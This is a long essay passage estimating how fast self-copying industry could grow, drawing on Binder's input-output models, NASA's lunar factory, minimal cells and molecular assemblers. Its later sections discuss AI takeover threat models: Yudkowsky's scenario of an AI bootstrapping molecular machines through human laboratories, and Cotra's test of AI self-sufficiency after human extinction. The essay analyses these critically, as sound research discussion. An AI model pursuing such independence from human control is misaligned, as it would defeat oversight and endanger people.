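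At a rate of 1.0 a year, the industry doubles in about eight months rather than a year, because new machines immediately start making more machines and growth compounds. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the rate. The industry would shrink if its equipment wore out at more than 125% a year, which means an average life of less than about ten months.

Delays matter more than one might expect. Suppose new equipment takes six months to install. The equipment that starts work today then came from a smaller industry, the one that existed six months ago. The growth rate *g* has to satisfy

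g = 1.25 × e^(−0.5g) − 0.25

which gives 0.65 instead of 1.0, and a doubling time of about 13 months.

### The calculation for a whole economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes the same calculation for the whole United States economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gave the details in *The AI industrial explosion* and its sequels.

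Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which list what each of 398 industries buys from every other, and added figures for how much equipment each industry holds and how fast that equipment wears out. The calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that the economy reinvests everything, and that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

Robots and computers also cost money, so Binder added them as two more industries. A $30,000 robot that works nearly every hour of the year replaces about $260,000 of labour a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces more than a hundred workers if human-level AI needs about as much computing as the central estimate for the brain.

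With these costs, the central growth rate is 0.788 a year, which means the industry doubles in under 11 months. This assumes that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance. At today's working hours the rate falls to 0.56, and if plants never stopped it would be 1.26.

The economy takes much longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself because robots are a small part of what the economy has to copy. In the fastest-growing economy, robot-making is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Construction's share of output rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%.

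The table shows how the central rate responds to less favourable assumptions, changing one thing at a time.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 11 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 |
| Structures take effect after 6 months, equipment after 5 weeks | 0.66 | 13 |
| Structures take effect after 2 years, equipment after 6 months | 0.46 | 18 |
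| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times the equipment | 0.77 | 11 |
| All mines and wells need five times the equipment | 0.50 | 17 |
| All power is nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 |
| All power is solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 |

In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about 40%. That seems significant, though Binder writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The economy would still double every 18 months, which is very fast.

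Ore depletion matters less because mining metals takes only a small share of the equipment. Among the bulk metals, copper is the worst affected. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, mining a ton of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment as it does today, though aluminium could replace much of the copper.

Oil is a more serious limit. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. According to *The AI industrial explosion*, doubling the world's stock of equipment and buildings by present methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains. To grow more than fivefold, an industry would therefore have to replace oil within about its first two doublings. The rates of 0.45 to 0.50 for electric economies are a better guide to sustained growth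 with present methods than the central rate. Even 0.45 is probably too high for solar power, because four hours of battery storage does not last the night. A reader pointed this out, and Binder agreed.

Binder also combined several of the penalties. With mining and fuel costs doubled, a six-month delay for structures and a one-month delay for equipment, the growth rate is 0.59 a year and the economy doubles in 14 months. If people consume part of the output, as a standard model of saving predicts, doubling takes about 2.2 years, though an industry with no people to supply would avoid that penalty.

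### Starting from the wrong mix

These rates apply once an economy has the right mix of industries. In the two-good example, an industry with 300 machines and only 50 plants should build only plants for a while. The US economy would also have to rebalance, and Binder modelled the change with a simplified table of 71 industries, holding consumption at today's level. In the model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months because today's output is far below what fast growth requires. Electricity grows most slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder expects it to double in about four years and again in another two.

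Tearing down existing buildings for parts hardly helps, because most of the surplus is housing, which people are living in and which is of little use for building factories.

A simpler model shows why a slow start causes only a modest delay. In it, investors put a fixed share of national income into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of income and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the automated sector makes up the difference in about seven doublings, which take about seven years.

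### Faster methods

Companies chose today's production methods for a world with expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder estimated how much an automated economy would gain by choosing different methods, without any new technology. It could leave out offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and run average plants as well as the best ones. It could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of that time.

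The more surprising gain comes from old methods. The growth rate calculated from US tables without labour costs has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with machines, which a self-copying economy has to make. If robots were cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and little machinery would be the better choice. Binder included methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as options in the model for the 97 industries whose products are comparable across those years. Together, these changes give a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling in four to eight months.

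This estimate is less secure than the first one. It assumes that factories using methods from different decades could supply one another, and nobody has run such a mixture. The direction of the result is still encouraging for a small seed, because older methods may need the least equipment per ton of output, provided the seed has enough robots to do the extra work.

An engineer who commented on the series suggested making everything smaller as well, because many machines finish a job faster when they have less distance to move and less material to cut. The engineer estimated that shrinking a machine shop fivefold, running it around the clock and using shorter-lived equipment could together cut its doubling time from about a year to five weeks. Furnaces and electric motors would not benefit from shrinking in the same way. Bacteria, which are far smaller, can double in under an hour.

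### The limit set by energy

Better technology could raise the rate further, but a power system can grow only as fast as it generates the energy needed to build more of itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited it, an industry that used all its power to make new panels could grow by at most a tenth of its size per day, doubling in about a week.

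Binder puts the payback time of utility-scale solar at about 1.6 years with present technology, counting everything the power industry buys. Most of a panel's material is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years, but a fast-growing industry could use thin films that last only one year. Binder puts the payback time at 10.4 days for a system with night-time storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

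The factories that make the panels take energy to build too. In a mature industry this cost is spread over decades of production, but in one that grows at rate *g* the average factory is only 1/*g* old. The faster the growth, the less each factory has produced, and the more of its building cost falls on each panel. Adding this cost, with time in days, gives

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The solution is about 0.054 a day, a doubling in 13 days. Delays in building and supplying the factories lengthen this to 16 days.

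This calculation gives an upper limit for one industry rather than a forecast for all of them. It relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder acknowledges that vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains than panels and might be slower to copy. The calculation does show that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year.

### Other estimates

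Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimated a similar rate before Binder. They describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Finally, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks. *The AI industrial explosion* cites their work among several estimates that agree on a doubling time of about a year after full automation. The agreement is reassuring, but all these estimates assume full automation and use the same few economies as a guide to production.

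*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases an estimate of robot growth on the profit from each robot. If a robot costs $100,000 and brings its owner $250,000 a year, it pays for itself in about five months. An owner who spent all the income on more robots could double their number in months. The authors call this a soft lower bound on the growth of robots, because outside investors would add money. But it is a poor guide to the growth of a closed industry, because it assumes the owner can buy robots from existing factories. A closed industry also has to copy the factories, which takes most of the time according to Binder's figures.

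In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a design that would start from desert soil. Small robots called auxons would run on ceramic tracks among solar panels, dig up dirt, extract metals and silicon from it in electric furnaces, and build more panels and more auxons. Freitas and Merkle give the doubling time as three to six months. The process uses only the ten most common elements in the soil, so the system need not dig up much more material than it uses. But Freitas and Merkle note that Lackner and Wendt did not list what the auxons, furnaces or chip plant would consist of, so they did not show that the system is closed. The furnaces would reach 2,300 °C, and hydrogen could leak from them and explode.

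A colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, would take about 16 years to cover North America, not the ten that Bass reported in *Robot, Build Thyself*. Ten years allows 20 doublings, which would expand the colony to about 5,600 square kilometres. The continent covers about 25 million square kilometres, which takes 32 doublings. Doubling every three months would shorten the time to eight years.

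Freitas and Merkle suggest that copying time rises with the fourth root of a machine's mass, and place the auxons, the 1980 lunar factory and a self-copying space probe close to this trend. The fit is very loose. The probe is about four and a half times as heavy as the lunar factory, so by this rule it should take about one and a half times as long to copy, but its designer allowed 54 times as long. The auxon figure of about 20 kilograms also seems to be the mass of a single robot, which cannot copy itself without the rest of the colony. All three copying times are designers' estimates, so they are weak evidence for any law.

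### Recomputing the lunar factory

The NASA team gave two formulas for the growth of its 100-ton factory. In the simpler one, each factory builds its own copy and the copy does nothing until it is complete. The number of factories, N, then doubles every working year after a year of setting up:

T = 1 + log₂N

Each factory makes 100 tons a year, so N factories should make 100 × N tons. But *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a copy of the relevant chapter of the NASA report, gives their output as 100 × log₂N, and so do Freitas and Zachary. This must be a mistake, because 512 factories would then make only 900 tons a year, while the report's own table gives 51,200.

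In the faster version, all the factories work together on the next one. Two factories finish it in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large numbers, this is the same as growth at a rate of 1.0 a year, as in the two-good example, with a doubling time of about 0.69 working years. The formula also seems to leave out a year. If setup takes the first year, a lone factory would have to build the second one in six months, although the design allows a year. Adding the missing year delays every later figure by one working year.

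| Working years | Calendar years | Output with separate copying (tons a year) | Output with cooperation, as the report gives it | Output with cooperation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million | 455,000 |
| 18 | 36 | 13.1 million | 3.7 billion | 1.4 billion |

After 18 working years, cooperation gives about 100 times the output of separate copying, even with the correction. The report says cooperative output would by then exceed 4 billion tons a year, roughly the world's annual industrial output at the time, but its table gives 3.7 billion.

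Lack of room could slow the growth before then. Two members of the study team calculated that square or hexagonal units packed on a flat surface run out of free sides after a few generations. After that, only the units at the edge can expand, and the total grows with the square of time instead of doubling repeatedly. The team replied that roads and power lines through the factory could keep the inner units supplied. The Moon's surface has room for about three billion seeds.

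### Could anything stop it?

One objection to annual doubling is that chip factories take years to build, though an economy that already has some can start more in advance. If a chip factory takes three years and everything doubles each year, the industry has to start building eight times the chip capacity it currently needs, which is feasible as long as chips are a small share of all equipment. Binder concedes that growth would slow more if AI needed a thousand times more computing than the brain, but expects the problem to be brief.

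Tasks that resist automation are harder to dismiss. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), output comes from a mixture of work by people and work by machines, and neither is a good substitute for the other. If machines do a share *I* of all tasks and *e* measures how easily one kind of work makes up for the other, then adding machines without limit brings output only up to

labour / (1 − I)^(1/(1 − e))

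in units where one worker without machines produces one unit. If *e* is zero, this is the earlier 1/(1 − *x*) rule, and automating 95% of tasks puts the ceiling at 20 times the output of an unautomated economy. If *e* is 0.5, the ceiling is 400 times.

Binder uses the stricter figure and argues that people will probably have automated the remaining tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. That growth takes a little over four doublings, so they would have about five years. This is plausible for an economy with people in it. But for an industry without people, the same formula gives zero output if any essential task still needs labour. Self-sufficient AI therefore requires the automation of every necessary task, no matter how fast the industry grows.

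Governments might also forbid the factories. Binder argues that production would then move to the nearest permissive state, and that a country that banned the factories would fall behind its rivals. In Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, the summary of an interview with Binder, the estimate of annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. Competition is a good reason to expect some country to allow the factories, but a two-year delay in a few essential industries would slow growth as much as the slow construction in the table above.

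Some readers asked who would buy so much. One answer is that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But that is only three or four doublings, and growth beyond that would depend on governments or companies that wanted industry for its own sake, for example in an arms race. A self-sufficient industry does not need customers, so a lack of buyers would not limit its growth.

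Economists who expect slower growth are often forecasting GDP rather than physical output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline. GDP weights goods by their prices, and the prices of machine-made goods would collapse if output doubled every year. Binder counts physical output, and only after automation is complete, so both views can be right if full automation comes late. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard economic models predict accelerating growth once AI automates labour, because a larger economy also produces more ideas, but it warns that unknown bottlenecks may be limiting growth today.

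The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. For oil, Binder's own figures support this. The disagreement is over how quickly an economy could switch to substitutes. Grilo's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) makes the fairest general criticism, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

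### A rate is not a size

None of these calculations can show how small a closed industry could be. Von Neumann's model assumes that production scales down without loss, so 200 machines and 100 plants grow at the same rate as two machines and one plant, or even a fiftieth of a machine and a hundredth of a plant. Binder's tables have the same property, because they give a fixed ratio of dollars of steel to dollars of cars, however many cars are made. *The AI industrial explosion* describes its result as the maximum growth rate for any economy with these methods, including one built from scratch, but this is true only if the economy is already large enough to use them.

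A 100-ton seed divided equally among 398 industries would give each about 250 kilograms. No steelworks, cement kiln or chip factory of the kind used in 2017 works at that size. A 100,000-ton seed would give each industry 250 tons, which is enough for some but not others. The 100-ton seed would need different methods, such as the four versatile processes of the lunar design, and no national statistics show how fast an industry using them would grow.

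If both seeds could grow at the same rate, starting with the one a thousand times smaller would add only about ten doubling times. Suppose the target is 4 billion tons of equipment, enough to match the 1980 report's figure for world output if the industry made its own mass each year. The number of doublings is log₂(target/seed), which is about 25 from 100 tons and 15 from 100,000 tons.

| Growth assumption | Doubling time (months) | Years from 100 tons | Years from 100,000 tons |
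|---|---|---|---|
| Auxons, slower estimate | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Binder's central case | 11 | 22 | 13 |
| With delays and costlier mining and fuel | 14 | 30 | 18 |
| Solar power with batteries | 18 | 39 | 24 |

In Binder's central case, starting with a 100-ton seed instead of a 100,000-ton one takes about nine years longer. A builder who already had 100 tons of suitable equipment, and would need more than nine years to gather 100,000, would finish sooner by starting at once.

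The small seed would probably grow more slowly at first, with crude tools and undersized plants, and that would change the choice. If its first ten doublings took two years each, it would need 20 years to reach 100,000 tons and 33 to reach the target. If its equipment wore out faster than the seed could replace it, the seed would never double.

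## Cells and molecular machines as the smallest replicators

Most of the seeds described so far weigh tons. The bacterium *E. coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram and, in good conditions, copies itself in 20 minutes without human help. Cells are the best proof that a closed system can be very small. They have also led some engineers to propose artificial machines on the same scale, which would copy themselves as fast as bacteria but make a much wider range of things.

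### Closure in a single cell

A cell works much like von Neumann's scheme. Its description is DNA, a long chain of four kinds of chemical letter. One group of enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) copies the DNA. Another group copies single genes into RNA, and molecular machines called ribosomes read the RNA and join amino acids into the protein it specifies. Ribosomes consist of protein and RNA, so a cell can make more of them. Other proteins take in food, extract energy from it and build the membrane that encloses the cell.

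*E. coli* can replicate on sugar and a few salts. The proteins in one of its ribosomes contain about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 20 a second, so a ribosome could make a set of its own proteins in about six minutes. The whole cell takes longer to copy because its ribosomes also have to make all its other proteins.

A cell can achieve closure in such a small space because it makes nearly all its tools by one process. Every enzyme is a chain of the same 20 amino acids, and most chains fold into shape by themselves. A cell usually needs one more gene to make a new enzyme, whereas a factory may need a separate furnace or chemical plant to make a new tool. This keeps *m*, the average number of new kinds of part that each part requires, close to zero in the NASA team's formula for the length of a parts list.

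However, the process is closed only for making cells. Bacteria do not make lathes or motors. A cell also cannot start from DNA and food alone, because it needs some of the molecules it will later make, and it gets these from its parent. Similarly, the bacterial network could sustain itself on 123 foods but could not start on them.

### The smallest working genome

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues tried to find out how few genes a cell can have. They began with a synthetic version of a goat bacterium, which has 901 genes and whose population doubles every hour. Their final version, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes and takes about three hours to double. Its genome is 531,000 letters long, shorter than that of any natural cell known to reproduce independently. At two bits a letter, that is about 130 kilobytes, or a 250,000th of the size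 of the description the NASA team expected its lunar factory to need.

Nearly half of the genes serve to read or preserve the genome. When Hutchison's team published the work, it could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes. Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) reported in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that about 15% of the protein-coding genes were still unexplained, and predicted functions for about a quarter of those. A builder can evidently keep a closed system running without knowing what every part does, but would have trouble redesigning it.

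The smallest version grows more slowly than some larger ones. An intermediate version with 516 genes doubled every 92 minutes, and removing about 40 more genes roughly doubled that time. In a day of unlimited growth, one of the larger cells would leave about 50,000 descendants and one of the smaller cells 256. The team had repeatedly classed 37 of the removed genes as non-essential in earlier tests, but removing them all together, along with a set of genes for ribosomal RNA, slowed the cell down. A later version, JCVI-syn3A, put back 19 genes from the original genome. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that it has 493 genes and doubles in about two hours. The equivalent for an industrial seed would be a second bearing machine, which lets the seed grow faster without adding to the range of things it can make.

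### Small toolkits need rich surroundings

JCVI-syn3.0 can be so simple because its growth medium supplies nearly all the small molecules it needs, including amino acids, vitamins and the building blocks of DNA. The medium is full of glucose, for example, so Hutchison's team could delete 34 of the 36 genes for using other carbon sources. The team expected the cell to need more genes in a poorer medium.

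Natural microbes show the same trade-off over a wider range:

| Organism | Protein-coding genes (approximate) | What its surroundings supply |
|---|---|---|
| *Vidania*, smallest strains | 62–68 with known functions | Almost everything, from inside an insect's cells |
| JCVI-syn3.0 | 438 | Nearly all small molecules |
| *Ignicoccus hospitalis* | 1,440 | Carbon dioxide, hydrogen, sulphur and minerals |
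| *Prochlorococcus* | 1,800–1,900 | Sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| *E. coli* | 4,600 | Many different foods, or just sugar and salts |

The bacterium *Vidania* lives in sap-sucking insects called planthoppers. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes strains with the smallest known bacterial genomes, about a tenth as long as JCVI-syn3.0's. These strains have lost the enzymes that prepare amino acids for the ribosome, so they presumably depend on their host for machinery as well as food. They are closer to a component of the insect than to an independent replicator.

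*Ignicoccus*, at the other extreme, lives at hot vents on the sea floor and makes all its organic molecules from carbon dioxide. Podar, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *A genomic analysis of the archaeal system Ignicoccus hospitalis-Nanoarchaeum equitans*, described its genome as the smallest then known for an organism that does not need another species. *Prochlorococcus*, a marine bacterium, gets its energy from sunlight. According to *Genome Rearrangement Shapes Prochlorococcus Ecological Adaptation*, its smallest genomes are also the smallest of any photosynthetic organism that lives without a partner species. Plants live on similarly simple supplies but have far more genes. Thale cress, a small weed, has about 27,000, though many of them are used to build and run roots, leaves and flowers.

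Going from a rich broth to carbon dioxide, hydrogen and sulphur therefore takes about 1,000 extra genes, which makes the toolkit about three times as large. This comparison is rough because nobody has tried to remove the unnecessary genes from *Ignicoccus*, and many of *E. coli*'s genes let it cope with changing conditions rather than poor food. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* also reports DNA evidence of a free-living marine bacterium with only about 800 genes, but a free-living microbe may still eat what other organisms have made.

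The trade-off probably runs in the same direction in industry. A few robots in a warehouse full of motors and chips resemble *Vidania*, while a seed that starts on bare rock resembles *Ignicoccus*. *The evolution of early cellular systems* mentions the view that organisms which feed themselves are the fairer model of a minimal cell, and they are certainly fairer for a seed without suppliers. But the factor of three is unlikely to carry over, because a cell can make another nutrient by adding a few enzymes that its ribosomes can already build, whereas a workshop that needs to make its own steel has to add a steelworks.

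### Building a cell from parts

Hutchison's team made a new genome but put it into an existing cell, whose machinery read it. Building the machinery as well is harder. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) argued that a self-replicating chemical system supplied only with small molecules had become conceivable.

The closest anyone has come to building a self-replicating cell from scratch is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) explains that the group put DNA, enzymes and other non-living components inside a membrane, and the result grew, copied its DNA and divided. Earlier attempts had failed at division because natural cells use a complicated internal scaffold for it. SpudCell has no scaffold, and instead proteins crowd onto its membrane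 and bend it until it splits.

SpudCell is still far from closure. Its genome has no genes for processing food or for making ribosomes, the most important machines in the cell. The researchers therefore supply sugar, enzymes and *E. coli* ribosomes as vitamin parts, in small droplets that merge with the cell.

Even with them, the cells falter after about five divisions. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, gives two possible reasons. The ribosomes may become too dilute, and the genome is in several pieces that do not always reach both daughters. After five divisions, only about 30% of the cells have a complete genome. Complete cells would still multiply despite that loss, because one cell that divides five times has 32 descendants, about ten of them complete. The lack of new ribosomes is more serious, because a cell that cannot make them will always depend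 on deliveries. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who was not involved, told Youmshajekian that full self-replication was still "pretty far away".

### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed a different kind of microscopic replicator called the assembler, a programmable machine that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together at exact positions. It would be a universal constructor whose parts are atoms and small molecules. *Nanosystems* (1992) described the engineering in more detail, with stiff arms, gears and conveyors of diamond-like material operating in a vacuum.

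Small machines could work fast because their parts have less distance to travel. If the tip of an arm moves at the same speed whatever its length, an arm a tenth as long finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. A scaled-down copy takes the same number of movements to build, so copying time falls in proportion to length. If a metre-long arm consists of 4 million pieces and places one piece a second, it would take 46 days to place the pieces for another arm. An arm 100 nanometres long is ten million times shorter, so at the same tip speed it would take 0.4 seconds.

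Drexler's design is more conservative than this. Freitas and Merkle describe an arm of about 4 million atoms in 50 parts that places a million atoms a second, so it handles its own mass in about 4 seconds. They calculate that a chip-making machine takes 24 days to produce its own mass in chips, about 500,000 times as long. As noted earlier, 24 days is probably far too short, so the gap is probably even wider.

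But the two figures are not directly comparable. A pile of chips is not a copy of the machine that made them, and the arm cannot copy itself in 4 seconds. It also needs a vacuum, power, instructions, a supply of prepared molecules and a way to assemble its 50 parts. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimated that a complete manufacturing system would take about an hour to make its own mass. The rate of a million atoms a second is an untested design target.

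### The argument for skipping industry

If such machines are possible, a very capable AI might not need steelworks or chip factories to become self-sufficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) and again in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his scenario, an AI designs biological molecules, has existing laboratories make them, and uses them as crude molecular machines to build better ones. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar route.

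The case that an AI could build molecular machines is strongest when it starts from biology. Cells show that programmable molecular machinery works and can copy itself from cheap materials. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, while the bonds in diamond are far stronger, so evolution has probably not produced the best machines physics allows. The laboratories that would make the first molecules already exist, so the AI would not have to do the physical work itself. The remaining work is mostly design, which such an AI would be best at.

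The size of the seed would hardly matter. A machine with the mass of a bacterium needs about 60 doublings to become a ton of machinery, which takes two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe such machines as coming after robot factories, whereas Yudkowsky expects that an AI could build them without building robot factories first.

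In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI begins by working out how proteins fold, which some people thought might be intractable. That step has since become much easier, because by the early 2020s the AI system AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins well. But a protein's shape isn't always enough to tell what it does. Mushegian's team had AlphaFold's predicted structures for the proteins of unknown function in JCVI-syn3.0 and still could not work out what most of them do.

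### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that assemblers are impossible. He had two main objections. First, a chemical reaction involves all the atoms near the new bond, so an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one, and there isn't room for all the fingers because they are also made of atoms. Second, atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

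Drexler and several colleagues replied that an assembler does not need a finger for every atom. It holds one reactive molecule in a tool, and ordinary bonds keep the neighbouring atoms in place. Ribosomes and enzymes already control reactions without Smalley's fingers. A tool can also release an atom that sticks to it if the atom binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water. He argued that machines that work in water could not make steel, copper or silicon crystals, and that nobody knew of chemistry with the same control outside water. He added that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. Drexler answered that his machines, unlike enzymes, would work without a solvent, and that they would prevent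 most unwanted reactions by holding molecules in position so that the wrong ones never met.

Drexler made the stronger case on whether molecular assemblers are impossible. Researchers have used the fine tip of a probe microscope to bond a single molecule to a single atom, and in 2003 a Japanese group removed one silicon atom from a surface and put another back by mechanical contact alone. But these experiments show control over only a few reactions, and an assembler needs enough of them to build its own tools. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) proposes nine molecular tools made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium that, according to its calculations, can build diamond and remake one another. This theoretical closure covers the tool tips but not the arms that hold them, and nobody appears to have built the full set.

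### The missing first assembler

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, no assembler exists. An assembler of the kind proposed could easily build another, but the first must be built with other tools. A probe microscope is one candidate, but at one atom a minute, it would take more than seven years to place the 4 million atoms of Drexler's arm, even without mistakes.

Proteins are the other candidate, and Drexler proposed them as a starting point in 1981. But cells make a narrow range of things. Some organisms make glass shells, limestone or tiny magnets, but none makes copper wire, steel or computer chips. Smalley's remark about water is therefore a problem for Yudkowsky's scenario even if Drexler was right about assemblers. The first generation of machines would have to work in water and build a second generation that works outside it, and nobody has shown how to do that. An AI that could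 not do it might still use engineered cells to produce plastics, fuels and drugs, which would replace some chemical plants but not the chip factory.

Yudkowsky's scenario also assumes that the AI would need few experiments. Human designers needed repeated experiments in the minimal-cell project. Hutchison's team based its first genome on existing biological knowledge and limited data on which genes a cell could lose, but when the team tested the design in eight sections, only one worked. After better experiments, all eight sections of a second design worked separately, but a cell with all of them died. Either of two genes could do some vital jobs, and the designers had removed one gene in one section and its backup in another. The team needed four rounds of design and testing to reach JCVI-syn3.0. SpudCell also needed repeated adjustment before its borrowed systems would work together.

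These failures do not show how many rounds a much better designer would need. The main cause was poor data, and an AI might have noticed from the published research that some genes were backups for others. The rounds can also be quick, since Hutchison's team could build a whole genome in less than three weeks. But a designer cannot learn from published papers what an unstudied gene does, and much less has been published about molecular machines outside water than about bacteria. The AI could try to simulate what it could not look up, but someone would have to build the design to find the simulation's errors. Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligent AI would need far fewer experiments than people do, but it seems much less likely that it would need almost none, and each experiment would depend on laboratories that people run.

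### Nanofactories instead of replicators

Drexler later dropped the idea that molecular manufacturing needs self-copying devices. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that such devices would be harder to design than simpler alternatives. They preferred the nanofactory, a box in which many tiny machines, each fixed in place and doing one job, make small parts and join them into larger ones. None of these machines could copy itself or survive outside the box. *Engines of Creation* had helped to start public fears that runaway replicators would consume the natural world, and the new proposal was partly a response to those fears.

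A nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory, so the number of factories could double just as fast. The change resembles the NASA team's choice between a single self-copying unit and a growing population of specialised machines. The individual machines become simpler, but the system still needs closure. Like JCVI-syn3.0, the nanofactory in this plan depends on a rich outside supply, in its case purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. To do without suppliers, it would also have to make the equipment that purifies its chemicals and generates its power.

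## What an AI system would start with

An AI system would start inside a working economy, unlike a seed factory on the Moon, which has to bring whatever it cannot make from rock. The AI system could buy machines, order parts from existing factories and pay people to do whatever its own equipment could not. How small its toolkit could be depends on whether that economy keeps running.

While trade continues, an AI system needs only money, a way to communicate and people willing to deal with it. It can buy its vitamin parts, the ones it can't make itself, such as chips, bearings and steel, as other manufacturers do. It could direct a large industry and expand it quickly without coming close to closure, the ability to make all its own parts. But suppliers could refuse to sell, workers could walk out, and a government could cut off its power.

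Trade could also fail without anyone intending it. dnhkng argues that AI will put so many office workers out of work that demand will collapse, and the chip industry with it. On this view, a universal basic income would not help enough, because it would restore consumer spending but not the corporate and government investment that pays for new chip technology. But dnhkng overlooks demand from AI companies, which matters most to AI and might survive a slump in everything else. As Cotra pointed out in her debate with Lee, these companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips.

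If human labour vanished, money would be worthless. The seed would be the computers, robots and power plants the system could operate by itself, plus any stocks people had left behind. It would need capability closure, because every pump and transformer would eventually fail and nobody would be there to supply another.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra set out a test for self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems passes if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

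A population of AI copies could at first grow without building anything, by making its software more efficient. Each halving of the computing a copy needs would let twice as many run on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, more copies would need more chips, and robots would have to mine the quartz for them. In the long run, the population would also have to find new ores and energy sources as the old ones ran low, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

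The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run every power plant but people still did, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this a strength, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

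She chose this milestone because of its connection to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually stop running too. But she adds that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for physical work. Self-sufficiency is therefore a poor test of whether a takeover is possible.

In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by asking what would happen to an industry if all its people left. Farming today would stop completely, even with good tractors. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce at least a little by themselves. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

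To survive by itself, an industry needs throughput closure, so self-sufficiency comes somewhat later than adequacy. Suppose that each year the industry behind AI makes half its own mass of equipment while people work in it, and 10% of its equipment wears out. If losing the people cut output by 90%, the industry would still make 5% a year and count as adequate, but it would shrink by 5% a year. To hold its size, it could lose no more than 80% of its output.

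### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. She expects AI research to be automated first. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and the main remaining work would be to deploy them widely and build enough robots for them to operate.

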